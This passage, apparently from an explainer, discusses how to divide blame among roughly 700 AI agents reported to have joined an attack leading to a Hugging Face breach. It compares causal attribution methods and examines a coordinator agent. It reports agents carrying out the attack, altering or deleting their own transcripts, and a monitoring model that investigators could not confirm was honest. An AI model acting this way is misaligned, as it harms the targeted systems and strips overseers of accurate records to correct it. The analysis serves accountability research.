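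An online explainer, *The Hugging Face Incident*, describes the 700 as agents whose transcripts showed evidence that they had participated. The investigators could not have read all the transcripts in the time available. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that agents had also found ways to alter or delete their own transcripts. The figure of 700 is therefore an estimate and could be too high or too low.

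Even an exact count of participants would answer only part of the formal question. Participation is closest to contributing in the NESS sense, but the two can differ. An agent that joined the attack but produced nothing the others used would not be a NESS cause. Another agent could have made the attack possible by sharing research on the board, without joining the attack itself. Participation also doesn't show that an agent was a but-for cause, because with hundreds of agents working on the same problem, removing one might often have made no difference.

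The agents did not all have the same role. Shivam reports that one agent issued about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that came from this agent directly or through others. If the sample was random, the true proportion could be from 17% to 48%. But this proportion measures how far the agent's assignments spread, and another agent might have taken over if it had been absent.

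The methods above would treat this coordinator differently. Tang and colleagues' method would repeat the other agents' actions whether or not the coordinator had asked for them, so the coordinator would get little or no blame for assigning them. Jiang and colleagues' method would give the coordinator a share of the blame wherever the attack used work that depended on its messages. An Aumann–Shapley calculation would first need a formula for the harm, and if the formula counted messages, the agents that sent the most messages would get the largest shares.

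The papers that introduced these methods test them on simulations, Bluesky data and written tasks rather than on incidents like this one. Even with only the 700 participants as players, applying the first method here with 1,000 random orders would take 700,000 re-runs of an attack that lasted several days, and nobody could run them against Hugging Face's real servers. The semantic method needs only the log, but this log contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and some of the agents' transcripts may not have been accurate.

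Dividing the harm among the agents would also not help decide who should pay for it, because OpenAI ran them all. For that purpose, it makes more sense to include OpenAI's own decisions in the causal model. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover both what the agents did and root causes, such as whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. A security manager quoted by TechCentral.ie blamed the researchers for giving the models about 200 impossible tasks. OpenAI could test that claim in a sealed copy of the system by repeating the evaluation several times with the impossible tasks and several times with solvable ones.
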